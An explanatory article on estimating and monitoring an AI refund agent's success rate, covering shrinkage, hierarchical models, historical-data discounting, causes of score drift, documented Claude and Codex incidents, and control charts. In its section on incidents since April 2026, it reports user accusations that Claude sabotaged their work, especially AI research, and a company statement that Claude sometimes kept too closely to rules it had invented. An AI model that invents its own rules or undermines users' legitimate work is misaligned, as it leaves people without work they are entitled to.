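Suppose the shop starts selling furniture. It has graded 10 furniture returns, and the agent passed 6. Wilson's method puts the agent's true success rate on furniture between 31% and 83%, a range too wide to be much use. But the shop also has 1,200 grades from other requests, 90% of them passes, and the agent handles furniture with the same model, instructions and tools.

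Complete pooling adds the 10 furniture grades to the 1,200 and gives furniture the same estimate as everything else, 89.8%. Without pooling, the estimate comes from the 10 grades alone and is 60%. Neither estimate is convincing. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would pass six or fewer of ten episodes only 1.3% of the time, so the furniture grades are evidence of a problem. However, if the shop had 60 kinds of request with 10 grades each, and the agent succeeded 90% of the time on all of them, there would be a 54% chance that at least one kind scored 60% or lower.

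Partial pooling moves the estimate from a small record part of the way toward the average of a related group, which is called shrinkage. The estimate moves further when the record is smaller.

### A prior worth 20 episodes

For pass/fail grades, partial pooling can start from a Beta distribution. A Beta(18, 2) prior has a mean of 90% and has the same weight as 20 graded episodes, 18 of them passes. Adding the furniture record of 6 passes and 4 fails gives Beta(24, 6), with a mean of 24/30, or 80%. The 95% credible interval runs from 64% to 92%. If the agent had passed 60 of 100 furniture returns instead, the same prior would give a mean of 65%.

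*Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends this method to grades with more than two levels, such as partial credit.

The prior's mean comes from the shop's other grades, but so far nothing justifies the figure of 20 episodes.

### Credibility theory

Insurers have long had the same problem. A small firm may have only a few years of claims, so a premium based on those alone would swing widely, while a premium based on the whole industry would ignore the firm's own record. *Chapter 18 Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, from an actuarial textbook, describes the usual solution as a weighted average of the customer's own claims and the old premium. The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published the best-known formula for the weight in 1967:

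estimate = Z × own average + (1 − Z) × group average, where Z = n/(n + k).

Here n is the size of the unit's own record. For furniture, n is 10 and k is 20, so Z is 1/3 and the estimate is 1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 90% = 80%. The Beta calculation gives the same answer because it is the same formula. With s passes in n episodes and a prior worth k episodes at a rate m,

(s + km)/(n + k) = [n/(n + k)] × (s/n) + [k/(n + k)] × m.

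Bühlmann's k is the average variance within units divided by the variance between units' true averages. If units differ a lot, k is small and each unit's own record gets more weight. For a Beta(a, b) prior, k equals a + b.

The shop can therefore estimate k from its existing grades. Suppose it sorts the 1,200 grades into 12 departments of 100 each, and the departments' pass rates have a variance of 0.0052, or a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The average variance of grades within a department is 0.086, so chance adds about 0.086/100 = 0.0009 to the variance of the pass rates. The remaining 0.0043 reflects real differences between departments, and k is 0.086/0.0043 = 20.

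The Society of Actuaries calls this approach least squares credibility, because it seeks the weighted average with the smallest expected squared error. If departments' true rates vary as much as the calculation suggests, the typical (root-mean-square) errors for departments with 10 grades are:

| Method | Estimate for furniture | Typical error across departments |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 60% | 9.3 points |
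| Complete pooling | 90% | 6.5 points |
| Partial pooling, k = 20 | 80% | 5.3 points |

These errors are averages across departments, and shrinkage can make the estimate for a particular department worse. Twelve departments also give only a rough estimate of the variance between them. The data are consistent with a k from about 6 to 50, which would put the furniture estimate between 71% and 85%.

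### Effects for task, configuration and grader

A hierarchical model applies shrinkage to several groupings at once. The shop's could be

logit(p) = μ + task effect + configuration effect + grader effect,

where p is the chance that a grader passes an episode and logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. Using logits keeps p between 0 and 100% however the effects add up. The model assumes that each type of effect follows a normal distribution around zero, and it estimates a separate spread for tasks, configurations and graders. If configurations turn out to differ little, it shrinks their effects almost to zero.

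For example, suppose μ is 2.2, which corresponds to a pass rate of 90%. A furniture effect of −0.8 lowers the total to 1.4, so a typical grader would pass 80% of furniture returns. A strict grader with an effect of −0.5 would pass 71%. If she graded most of the furniture returns, the model would attribute part of the low score to her. It can separate her strictness from the difficulty of furniture returns only if she also grades other kinds of request and other people grade some furniture returns. The model can't detect leniency that all the graders share.

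Hierarchical models also account for repeated grades from the same person, which would otherwise make the results look too certain. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of Gemini models for teaching, used them because each expert assessed each system several times. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that in defence testing, a similar effect for each day can account for daily variation in a system's performance.

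### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for using these models in AI evaluation, and demonstrates the method in three cases. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. They argue that because agent tests can cost hundreds of dollars per task, evaluators will often have fewer than 20 results.

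In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding problems and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its success rate at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average would be about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two rates. Luettgau and colleagues present this as a correction, but giving the domains equal weight is also a choice about the task mix.

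The second case compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Conventional t-tests showed significant differences on two of them, and the hierarchical model gave similar results. On DS-1000, a coding benchmark, the hierarchical model's intervals for the two systems were 34–40% and 47–53%. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a blog post about the paper, says the method showed no meaningful differences where t-tests did, but the paper's intervals for these two benchmarks don't overlap. The benchmarks had between 257 and 3,498 questions, so shrinkage changed the estimates only slightly. Neither case tests the claim that the method works with very little data.

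The third case is closer to agent work. Four models attempted the 165 tasks in GAIA about ten times each, some at several levels of reasoning effort, producing 11,650 results. On most tasks the results were either all passes or all fails. A Beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own success rate, predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial model. By its estimates, more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

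Results that follow the GAIA pattern need less shrinkage. A Beta distribution with peaks at 0 and 100% has a + b below 2, so k is also below 2, and two attempts at a task are enough to give its own record more than half the weight. Shrinking a consistent agent's results with k = 20 would hide which tasks it always fails.

The paper's prior for the spread between domains in its first two cases would cause trouble if the shop copied it, because its scale is only 0.1 in logits. The thousands of answers in those cases could outweigh that prior, but a small data set might not. The shop's departments have a spread of about 0.7. If the true spread were 0.1, k would be about 1,100, and the 10 furniture grades would hardly count. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before using it.

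They also say that two success rates are equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. Furniture's interval, 64% to 92%, contains the interval for the other 1,200 grades, 88.2% to 91.6%, only because the shop has graded so few furniture returns. The two rates would therefore count as equivalent under this rule, even though the same Beta calculation gives a 94% probability that the furniture rate is below 90%.

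*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) later used hierarchical models to check whether ending an evaluation early would change the conclusions. It compared full runs of 2,000 trials with shortened ones and pooled the results, partly to settle cases that were inconclusive on their own.

### NIST's mixed models

Keller and colleagues applied a similar method, the generalized linear mixed model, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It estimates each question's difficulty along with each language model's ability. It gave much the same scores as simpler methods, with narrower intervals for performance on the wider population of similar questions. The method requires more assumptions about how the results arise, and Keller and colleagues claim the gain in precision only when the mixed model fits the data well.

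NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes two tasks on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. In one, the models solved word problems about small tables, and in the other, they judged whether arguments were logically valid. They were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their scores varied more across the table questions. The right k for estimating performance on a single question is therefore smaller for the table task, even though the averages are about the same.

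In the NIST results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models. The shop's employees could be just as wrong about which requests are "complex" for an agent, so the shop should check that its grades support the label before shrinking estimates toward the average for complex requests.

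### Old grades after an update

A version change raises the same problem. Suppose the shop replaces the agent's model. The old version passed 1,080 of 1,200 graded episodes (90%), and the new one passes 40 of its first 50 (80%). The shop must decide how much to rely on the old grades when assessing the new version, whether or not it counts as the same agent.

Discarding the old grades wastes evidence, because the instructions, tools and requests haven't changed. But if the shop keeps them all, they outnumber the new ones by 24 to 1. Even if the new version had passed only 25 of its 50 episodes, the combined estimate would be 88%.

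Medical researchers have a similar problem when they reuse patients from an earlier trial. One solution is the power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power α between 0 and 1, where 0 discards the old data and 1 counts it in full. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the pass/fail version. If the old record has x passes and y fails, and the prior before any data is Beta(c, d), the new prior is

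Beta(αx + c, αy + d).

With α = 0.05, the 1,200 old episodes count as 60, of which 54 are passes. If we leave out c and d, which make little difference here, the estimate for the new version is (54 + 40)/(60 + 50) = 85.5%.

| Old record | Counts as | Estimate for new version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 0 episodes | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| Discounted, α = 0.05 | 60 episodes | 85.5% | 78% to 91% |
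| Kept in full | 1,200 episodes | 89.6% | 88% to 91% |

The last two intervals are valid only if the chosen α is right. *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons for discounting old data: a large old data set can overwhelm a small new one, and conditions may differ. The first reason alone is weak, because old grades deserve full weight if nothing has changed.

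Credibility theory offers a better way to choose α. Counting the old record as 60 episodes means setting k to 60, which assumes that the new version's success rate will differ from the old one's by about 4 points (one standard deviation). If earlier updates typically changed the rate by that much, an α of 0.05 is reasonable. If they typically changed it by 10 points, the old record should count as only about 8 episodes.

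A shop with few past updates can instead check how much the choice of discount matters. *Evaluating treatments in rare indications warrants a Bayesian approach* describes a tipping-point analysis, which varies the discount until the decision changes. Suppose the shop will keep the new version only if its estimated success rate is at least 85%. The estimate reaches 85% when the old record counts as 50 episodes, or α = 0.042. The new version passes at α = 0.05, but nobody could justify choosing 0.05 over a value just below 0.042, so the shop should grade more episodes before it decides.

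The discount can also depend on how well the old and new results agree, which is called dynamic discounting. According to *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 draft guidance covers both fixed and dynamic discounts, including mixture priors. For example, the shop could give a 50% prior probability to the update having changed nothing and 50% to the new rate being anything from 0 to 100%. After 40 passes in 50, the probability that nothing changed falls to 44%, and the estimate is about 84%. After 45 passes in 50, that probability would rise to 90%, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the old record.

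Dynamic discounting works poorly with very few new grades, because real changes are then hard to detect. An agent that still succeeded 90% of the time would pass 40 or fewer of 50 episodes only 2.5% of the time, but 8 or fewer of 10 about 26% of the time. An observed rate of 80% over just 10 episodes is therefore weak evidence of a change.

### Bad hospitals that look average

Hospital rankings show why shrinkage is useful and how it can mislead. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, reanalysed death rates at 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper had named the best and worst. The rates varied more among small trusts, as expected from chance alone. Small units therefore tend to appear at both ends of a ranking. The statistician Howard Wainer made the same point about American schools, where small schools were overrepresented at both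 the top and bottom of test-score rankings.

Shrinkage removes much of this noise. Across 68 Swedish hospitals, death rates within 30 days of a first heart attack ranged from 3.5% to 17.3%. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)* reports that a hierarchical model narrowed this range to 6.3–12.2%.

However, some small hospitals really are worse. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, used a hierarchical model on its Hospital Compare website, which rated most hospitals as no different from the national average. *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2010) examined the model using 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. Hospitals that treat few heart attacks typically have higher death rates, and the model understated the difference.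 A later analysis of 377,615 patients, described in Chicago Booth's *How Health-Insurance Subsidies Can Help Patients and Hospitals*, found that the errors were worst for the smallest hospitals, because the model moved their estimates toward the national average.

Glance, Li and Dick's *Quality of Quality Measurement* (2016) used simulations to study the trade-off between missing low-quality hospitals and mislabelling average ones. OR Manager (2016) reports that when case numbers were small, hierarchical models missed 90.6% of low-quality hospitals, compared with 65.3% for models without shrinkage. But 38.9% of the hospitals that the models without shrinkage labelled low-quality were average, compared with 5.3% for hierarchical models.

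The shop would face the same trade-off if it graded 10 episodes of each kind of request and sent a kind to employees when its estimated success rate was below 80%. If the agent's true success rate on one kind were 60%, the raw pass rate would fall below that threshold 83% of the time, but the shrunken estimate (with k = 20) would do so only 37% of the time. If the true rate were 90%, the shop would send that kind to employees unnecessarily 7% of the time using the raw rate and 0.2% of the time using the shrunken estimate.

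Changing the threshold is part of the answer. When every kind has 10 grades, shrinkage doesn't change their order, and a threshold of 85% for the shrunken estimate flags the same kinds as 80% for the raw rate. The right threshold depends on how much harm each type of mistake does. Glance and colleagues favour hierarchical models if wrongly labelling an average hospital as bad does more harm than missing a bad one. For the shop, sending furniture returns to employees for a week takes some staff time, while leaving them with a bad agent leads to wrong refunds, so the shop should accept more false alarms.

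Along with the shrunken estimate, the shop should also report the probability that the agent's true success rate is below a stated limit. *Improving the statistical approach to health care provider profiling* (1997) points out that hierarchical models can give the probability that a hospital's true death rate exceeds such a limit. For furniture, there is a 74% probability that the success rate is below 85%. A manager who saw only the estimate of 80% could easily miss how likely the agent is to fall short.

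The more basic remedy is to shrink the estimate toward a better average. Silber and colleagues recommend including each hospital's number of patients in the model, so that it compares small hospitals with other small hospitals. If most furniture returns are complex, the shop should shrink the estimate toward the 70% success rate on complex requests instead of the overall 90%. With k still at 20, the estimate falls from 80% to 67%.

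The choice of average matters less as the record grows, and the shop can get more grades far more easily than a small hospital can get more patients. If the shop grades another 40 furniture returns and 24 pass, the estimate will be 69% using the overall average and 63% using the average for complex requests.

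## Why a score can rise or fall over time

More furniture grades will improve the shop's estimate only if the later grades measure the same thing as the earlier ones. Drift is a change in the agent, its tasks, its surroundings or its grader that alters the grades. A score can fall because the agent got worse, customers started making harder requests, a server or tool is failing, or the grader became stricter. It can also fall by chance.

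### A trend in self-driving tests

Pan and colleagues give an example of a trend that may be chance. The California records they studied contain 479 disengagements by four companies over 24 months. For each company, they fitted a model in which the expected number of disengagements in month t is

e^(α + βt) × miles driven that month.

Mileage is again the exposure, so β measures the change in the rate per mile. For Waymo, β was −0.021, so the rate fell by about 2% a month, or 38% from the first month to the last.

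The simplest version of the model assumes that disengagements happen independently. Monthly counts then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Under that assumption, the standard error of Waymo's β is 0.011, and the 95% interval runs from −0.043 to just above zero, which looks like weak evidence of improvement. To check the assumption, Pan and colleagues calculated

φ = [Σ(y − μ)²/μ] / (number of months − 2),

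where y is a month's count and μ is the count the model predicts. If the assumption holds, φ is about 1. For Waymo it was 2.03, so the counts varied about twice as much as the model allows. Multiplying the standard error by √2.03 raises it to 0.016. The interval then includes anything from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise, and Pan and colleagues recommend that Waymo keep monitoring instead of reporting progress.

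Clustered disengagements, such as several at the same roadworks, would produce this extra variation, and so would changes in the routes or the fleet. The correction widens the interval but does not identify the cause.

Cruise's disengagement rate fell by 7% a month and Pony AI's by 14%, and both falls remained clear after the correction. Even these falls don't prove that the software improved. A disengagement often depends on a human driver's decision to take over, so the rate would also fall if drivers became more willing to wait. Moving the tests to easier roads could lower it too.

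### Four kinds of change

Each kind of change calls for a different comparison, which holds the other three as steady as possible.

| What may have changed | Example for the shop | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | New model or instructions | Run the old and new configurations on the same fixed test set, on the same system and with the same grader |
| Tasks | More complex requests | Standardise the success rate to a fixed task mix |
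| Surroundings | Faulty server or slow order database | Replay the same requests with the same configuration on another system |
| Grader | Updated grading model | Regrade old transcripts with the present grader |

Suppose the shop's pass rate is 90% in weeks 1 to 6 and 84% in weeks 7 to 12. With 600 grades in each half, the fall is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The shop should check the grader first, because the other comparisons depend on its grades. When the current grader regrades the 600 transcripts from the first half, it passes 522 instead of 540. It has become stricter, which accounts for three of the six points. Complex requests have also risen from 20% to 28% of the work, and by standardising the mix, the shop finds that this accounts for about two more points.

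The remaining one-point drop could easily be due to chance, so the grades can't show whether the agent or its surroundings changed. A manager who saw only the two averages would probably have blamed the agent for the whole drop.

The three-point difference from the regrading is the most precise of these figures. Because the comparison is paired, its standard error is about 0.7 points, rather than the roughly 2 points that separate samples would give.

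### Drift in the grader

Some verdicts will change on regrading even if the grader hasn't, because language models vary from run to run. The shop can measure this variation by having the current grader grade the same transcripts twice. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, made a similar check on two versions of GPT-3.5 answering opinion-survey questions. Between the March and June 2023 versions, 27% of the answers changed. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%, so most of the change came from the update.

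People's standards drift too. If the shop uses a human reviewer, it can check for this by mixing some old transcripts, unmarked, in with the new ones after enough time has passed for her to forget her first verdicts.

Regrading works only if the saved record contains everything the first grader used, such as the state of the order database. The grader should also apply the policy in force at the time. Otherwise, if the shop has since cut its return period from 60 days to 30, many old refunds that were correct will look wrong. Regrading shows that the grader changed but not which version was right, so an expert has to read the 18 transcripts whose grade changed.

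### Wear and leakage in fixed test sets

A fixed test set becomes less useful as a team uses it. Suppose the engineers try 20 versions of the instructions on their 50 test requests, and all 20 have the same true success rate of 82.5% on the set. The best of the 20 will typically score 91% or 92% by luck. If the engineers choose that version and rerun the test, its score will probably drop by about nine points, although nothing has changed.

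A score can also rise because test requests leak into the model's training data, or because an engineer copies them into the agent's instructions as examples. If 10 of the 50 requests leak and the agent then always passes them, its score will rise from 82.5% to 86% with no benefit to customers. To reduce this risk, Chen, Zaharia and Zou built their programming test from the 50 newest easy problems on LeetCode, a practice site for programmers.

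A test set can also become too easy, or stop resembling the agent's work. The shop's 50 requests contain no furniture returns, so they can't reveal a decline in how the agent handles them. The shop can keep some requests hidden from the engineers and replace others regularly. Each time it replaces requests, it should run the same configuration on the old and new sets. If the configuration scores 82% on the old set and 78% on the new one, the four-point gap comes from the tasks or from chance, and the shop shouldn't report it as a decline.

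Vendors also withdraw old models. In 2023, OpenAI kept dated versions of its models available for only a few months (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*). Anyone who waits too long to compare an old model with a new one may no longer be able to run the old one.

### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. Many users already believed that GPT-4 had declined, and some news reports presented the study as proof. The models are long out of date, but the dispute shows how hard it is to interpret a change in a test score.

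In the study's first version, one task asked whether a number was prime, and all 500 numbers were. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composites of their own. GPT-4's revised results were:

| Test numbers | March | June |
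|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

A test made only of composites would have shown a large improvement. The March version did better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because theirs excluded numbers with a factor below 30. The March version could recognise numbers divisible by 2 or 5.

The result on the programming task depended just as heavily on the grading rule. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10% when the researchers graded the code as submitted, but rose from 52% to 70% when they removed the marks first.

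Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the study had mistaken changed behaviour for lost capability. They said a model gets its capabilities from its expensive initial training, while cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning affects which ones it displays. A later addition to the study partly supports them. GPT-4 was asked to count the "happy numbers" (defined by repeatedly adding the squares of a number's digits) in a short range. When told to think step by step, it scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it scored 27.0% and 32.0%. The June version was no worse at answering immediately, but it had largely stopped working through the problem when told to, and its average reply shrank from 2,164 characters to 10. This looks like a change in behaviour, although proving it would require a prompt that restored the March score.

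James Zou, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). For the refund shop, the distinction between behaviour and capability affects the remedy more than the score. Customers get the same wrong refunds either way, as Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept, but new instructions may be enough to fix a problem of behaviour.

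### Three server faults in August and September 2025

A model can also give worse answers because of faults in the systems that serve it, even when nobody has changed the model or its instructions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults of this kind that affected Claude.

| Fault | Began | Models | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's service by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September |
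| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rolled back by 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to Anthropic servers meant for a forthcoming version of the model that could read much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

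The second fault sometimes made very unlikely words probable, so that a reply in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious error. The third involved a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until August, when Anthropic's engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

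Faults like these could easily go unnoticed in an average. If 0.8% of the refund agent's episodes were affected and all of them failed, its success rate would fall from 90% to 89.3%. The shop would need about 28,000 grades in each period to detect that reliably. If 16% were affected, about 100 grades in each period would be enough. But 16% was the share in the worst single hour, and the shop handles only about 12 episodes an hour and grades fewer than one of them on average.

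Weekly averages also understate short faults. According to Anthropic's first notice, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the problem with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours. That is about a third of a week, so a weekly average would show only about a third of the decline.

A fault that affects few requests can still affect many people. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Even at a constant misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted, if each message were routed independently. But the routing was "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. Some users therefore had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing, which made their reports seem contradictory.

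Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its tests didn't capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's server change. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, which can reveal faults that a test on a healthy server would miss.

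A customer could have found much of the problem by sending the same prompts to Claude through both Anthropic's service and Bedrock, where the second and third faults never occurred. The customer would have had to repeat each prompt many times, because the compiler bug could spoil one attempt but not the next.

Faults can also arise between an agent and its tools. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex. Tibo and the Codex team's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports a combination of shifts in behaviour and smaller problems, with no single large cause. The developer John Zachary Fitch says he later found a fault that the investigation had missed. Since 1 October, Codex had been removing settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries, which could make those programs extremely slow. He reported the cause, with benchmarks,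 on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day. Running the same program with and without Codex would isolate such a fault.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Configuration changes caused the next incident. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three separate changes to Claude Code, one each to its settings, memory and instructions.

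- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users had waited so long for replies that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. The change affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.
- On 26 March, it began deleting Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The deletion should have happened once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug, which affected the same two models, on 10 April.
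- On 16 April, it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in most final replies. Combined with other changes to the instructions, this made its coding worse. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April. They affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7.

People who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. Anthropic says each change reached a different part of its traffic, but doesn't say how large each part was.

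A monthly average would have been hard to interpret because it would have combined periods with different problems. In April, the first two problems overlapped for seven days, the memory bug continued alone for three, none of the three problems was present for six, the word limits applied for four, and the remaining ten days came after the last repair.

Anthropic's tests detected at least some of the first change's effects, showing slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic judged the shorter waits worth the loss. Users disagreed, but most kept the default setting.

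The memory bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that ran without pausing would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* adds that staff were using different builds from the public. Their use therefore tested a different configuration.

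Several weeks of testing showed no harm from the word limits. Anthropic found the problem later, when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is the fixed-test-set comparison, and it detected the drop once the set was broad enough. With live grades alone, the shop would need almost 18 weeks of grading before the change and as many after it to reliably detect a fall from 90% to 87%.

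Records of how an agent works may show a change sooner than its pass rate does. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from investigating first toward editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, and a change in working habits isn't always a decline, but the symptoms she described match the causes Anthropic found.

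### Incidents since April 2026

Some later incidents were outages, which are easier to notice than worse answers. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that on 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models returned errors for 37 minutes, and Opus 4.8 had a similar error rate for another 80 minutes. The 27 November incident in Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) also involved errors, despite the title. An outage can still distort a score. If the shop leaves unfinished episodes out of its sample, its success rate will stay at 90% while customers wait for refunds.

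Complaints in November were harder to assess. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна reported in *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* that some users had accused Claude of sabotaging their work, especially AI research. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to do this. He acknowledged a bug in the first two days of Claude Fable 5, and said that on long tasks Claude sometimes stuck too closely to rules it had made up. He also said that Anthropic had deliberately limited some research abilities in Fable 5.2, which would be a configuration change.

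Some of the users had asked Claude to explain itself. The software founder Drew Breunig objected that such explanations prove nothing, because the model nearly always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right. To find out why its agent's score fell, the refund shop should likewise rely on comparisons, not on the agent's explanation.

### Drift within one session

An agent's behaviour can also change during a single long session, because everything said and done so far becomes part of the model's input. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real sessions, mostly coding, from 29 volunteers. At several points in a session, they asked a copy of it an unrelated question, such as which programming language it preferred, then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the work. For comparison, they asked the same model the same question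 after meaningless filler text of the same length. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to an assistant's usual manner.

In 17 of the 23 models tested on one representative session, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The shift was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. It usually persisted when the agent summarised its history to save space, but a short reminder of the expected manner reversed it in nearly all the models tested.

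These scores measure how the agents behaved, not whether they succeeded. When the agents continued the same task, the real history made their tool calls more accurate, probably because it contained useful information. In ordinary chat without tools, the same history made the models break formatting instructions and write longer responses. Language models used as judges also agreed only moderately on the scores.

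Drift within a session need not change a weekly average, because each new session starts afresh. Suppose the shop's agent handled many requests per session, and succeeded on 92% of early requests and 82% of late ones. If a fifth of each week's requests came late in a session, the weekly success rate would stay at 90%. To isolate the effect, the shop could replay late requests in a fresh session. The memory bug in Claude Code combined both kinds of drift, since it began on a particular date and users saw the agent grow forgetful partway through a session.

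Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, makes much more dramatic claims about long use, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from deployed agents. They also compare workflows that scored high on a stability index with others that scored low. The index counts errors and human interventions, so part of the gap results from how the groups were defined. In the simulation, drift accelerates as interactions accumulate. Ding and colleagues saw no such steady worsening in real sessions, although they measured something different.

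## Detecting deterioration while it is happening

To notice a fall in the score early, the shop has to check the grades as they arrive, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the shop tests each week's 100 grades against the usual 90%, at the 5% significance level. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, over 12 weeks and 93% over a year.

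Testing all the accumulated grades each week would lower the 12-week risk of a false alarm to about 21%, because successive tests share most of their data. But the risk keeps growing as long as the shop keeps testing. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated indefinitely, even when the model is stable.

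Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured false alarms in a system where one language model scores another's output. According to Li, the usual industry practice is to rerun a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window each time a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of the 60 detections came before the change.

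### False alarms and delay

Three quantities describe an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the chance that a single check sets off the alarm when the agent has not changed. The average run length is the average time until the alarm signals, which for an unchanged agent is the average time until a false alarm. The detection delay is the time between a real change and the signal. An alarm that requires stronger evidence gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

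Factories have used control charts to manage this trade-off for a century. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes three such charts for medical AI.

The oldest control chart, the Shewhart chart, signals when the latest result is too far from normal, traditionally more than three standard deviations. For the shop's weekly score that limit is 90 − 3 × 3 = 81%, so the chart signals at 20 or more failures in 100. An unchanged agent has such a week about once in 505 weeks, while an agent whose success rate has fallen to 85% has one about every nine weeks. The chart is slow to detect this drop because it ignores earlier weeks, so five mediocre weeks in a row don't trigger a signal if none of them would alone.

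An EWMA chart plots the exponentially weighted score described earlier instead of the latest result. With a weight of 0.25 on the newest week, that score has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so a lower limit set at three standard deviations is 86.6%.

The CUSUM, or cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up evidence for one particular change. To watch for a rise in failures from 10% to 15%, the shop would:

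1. Start the score at 0.
2. Add ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405 for each failure.
3. Subtract ln(0.90/0.85) = 0.057 for each pass.
4. Reset the score to 0 whenever it would go below 0.
5. Signal when the score reaches 4.

Each grade changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely that grade is at a 15% failure rate than at 10%. About seven passes cancel one failure, and ten failures in a row are enough to trigger a signal. Because the score can't go below zero, a long good record can't hide a later decline. The last time the score was at zero roughly dates the start of the decline, and the shop can compare that date with its log of changes.

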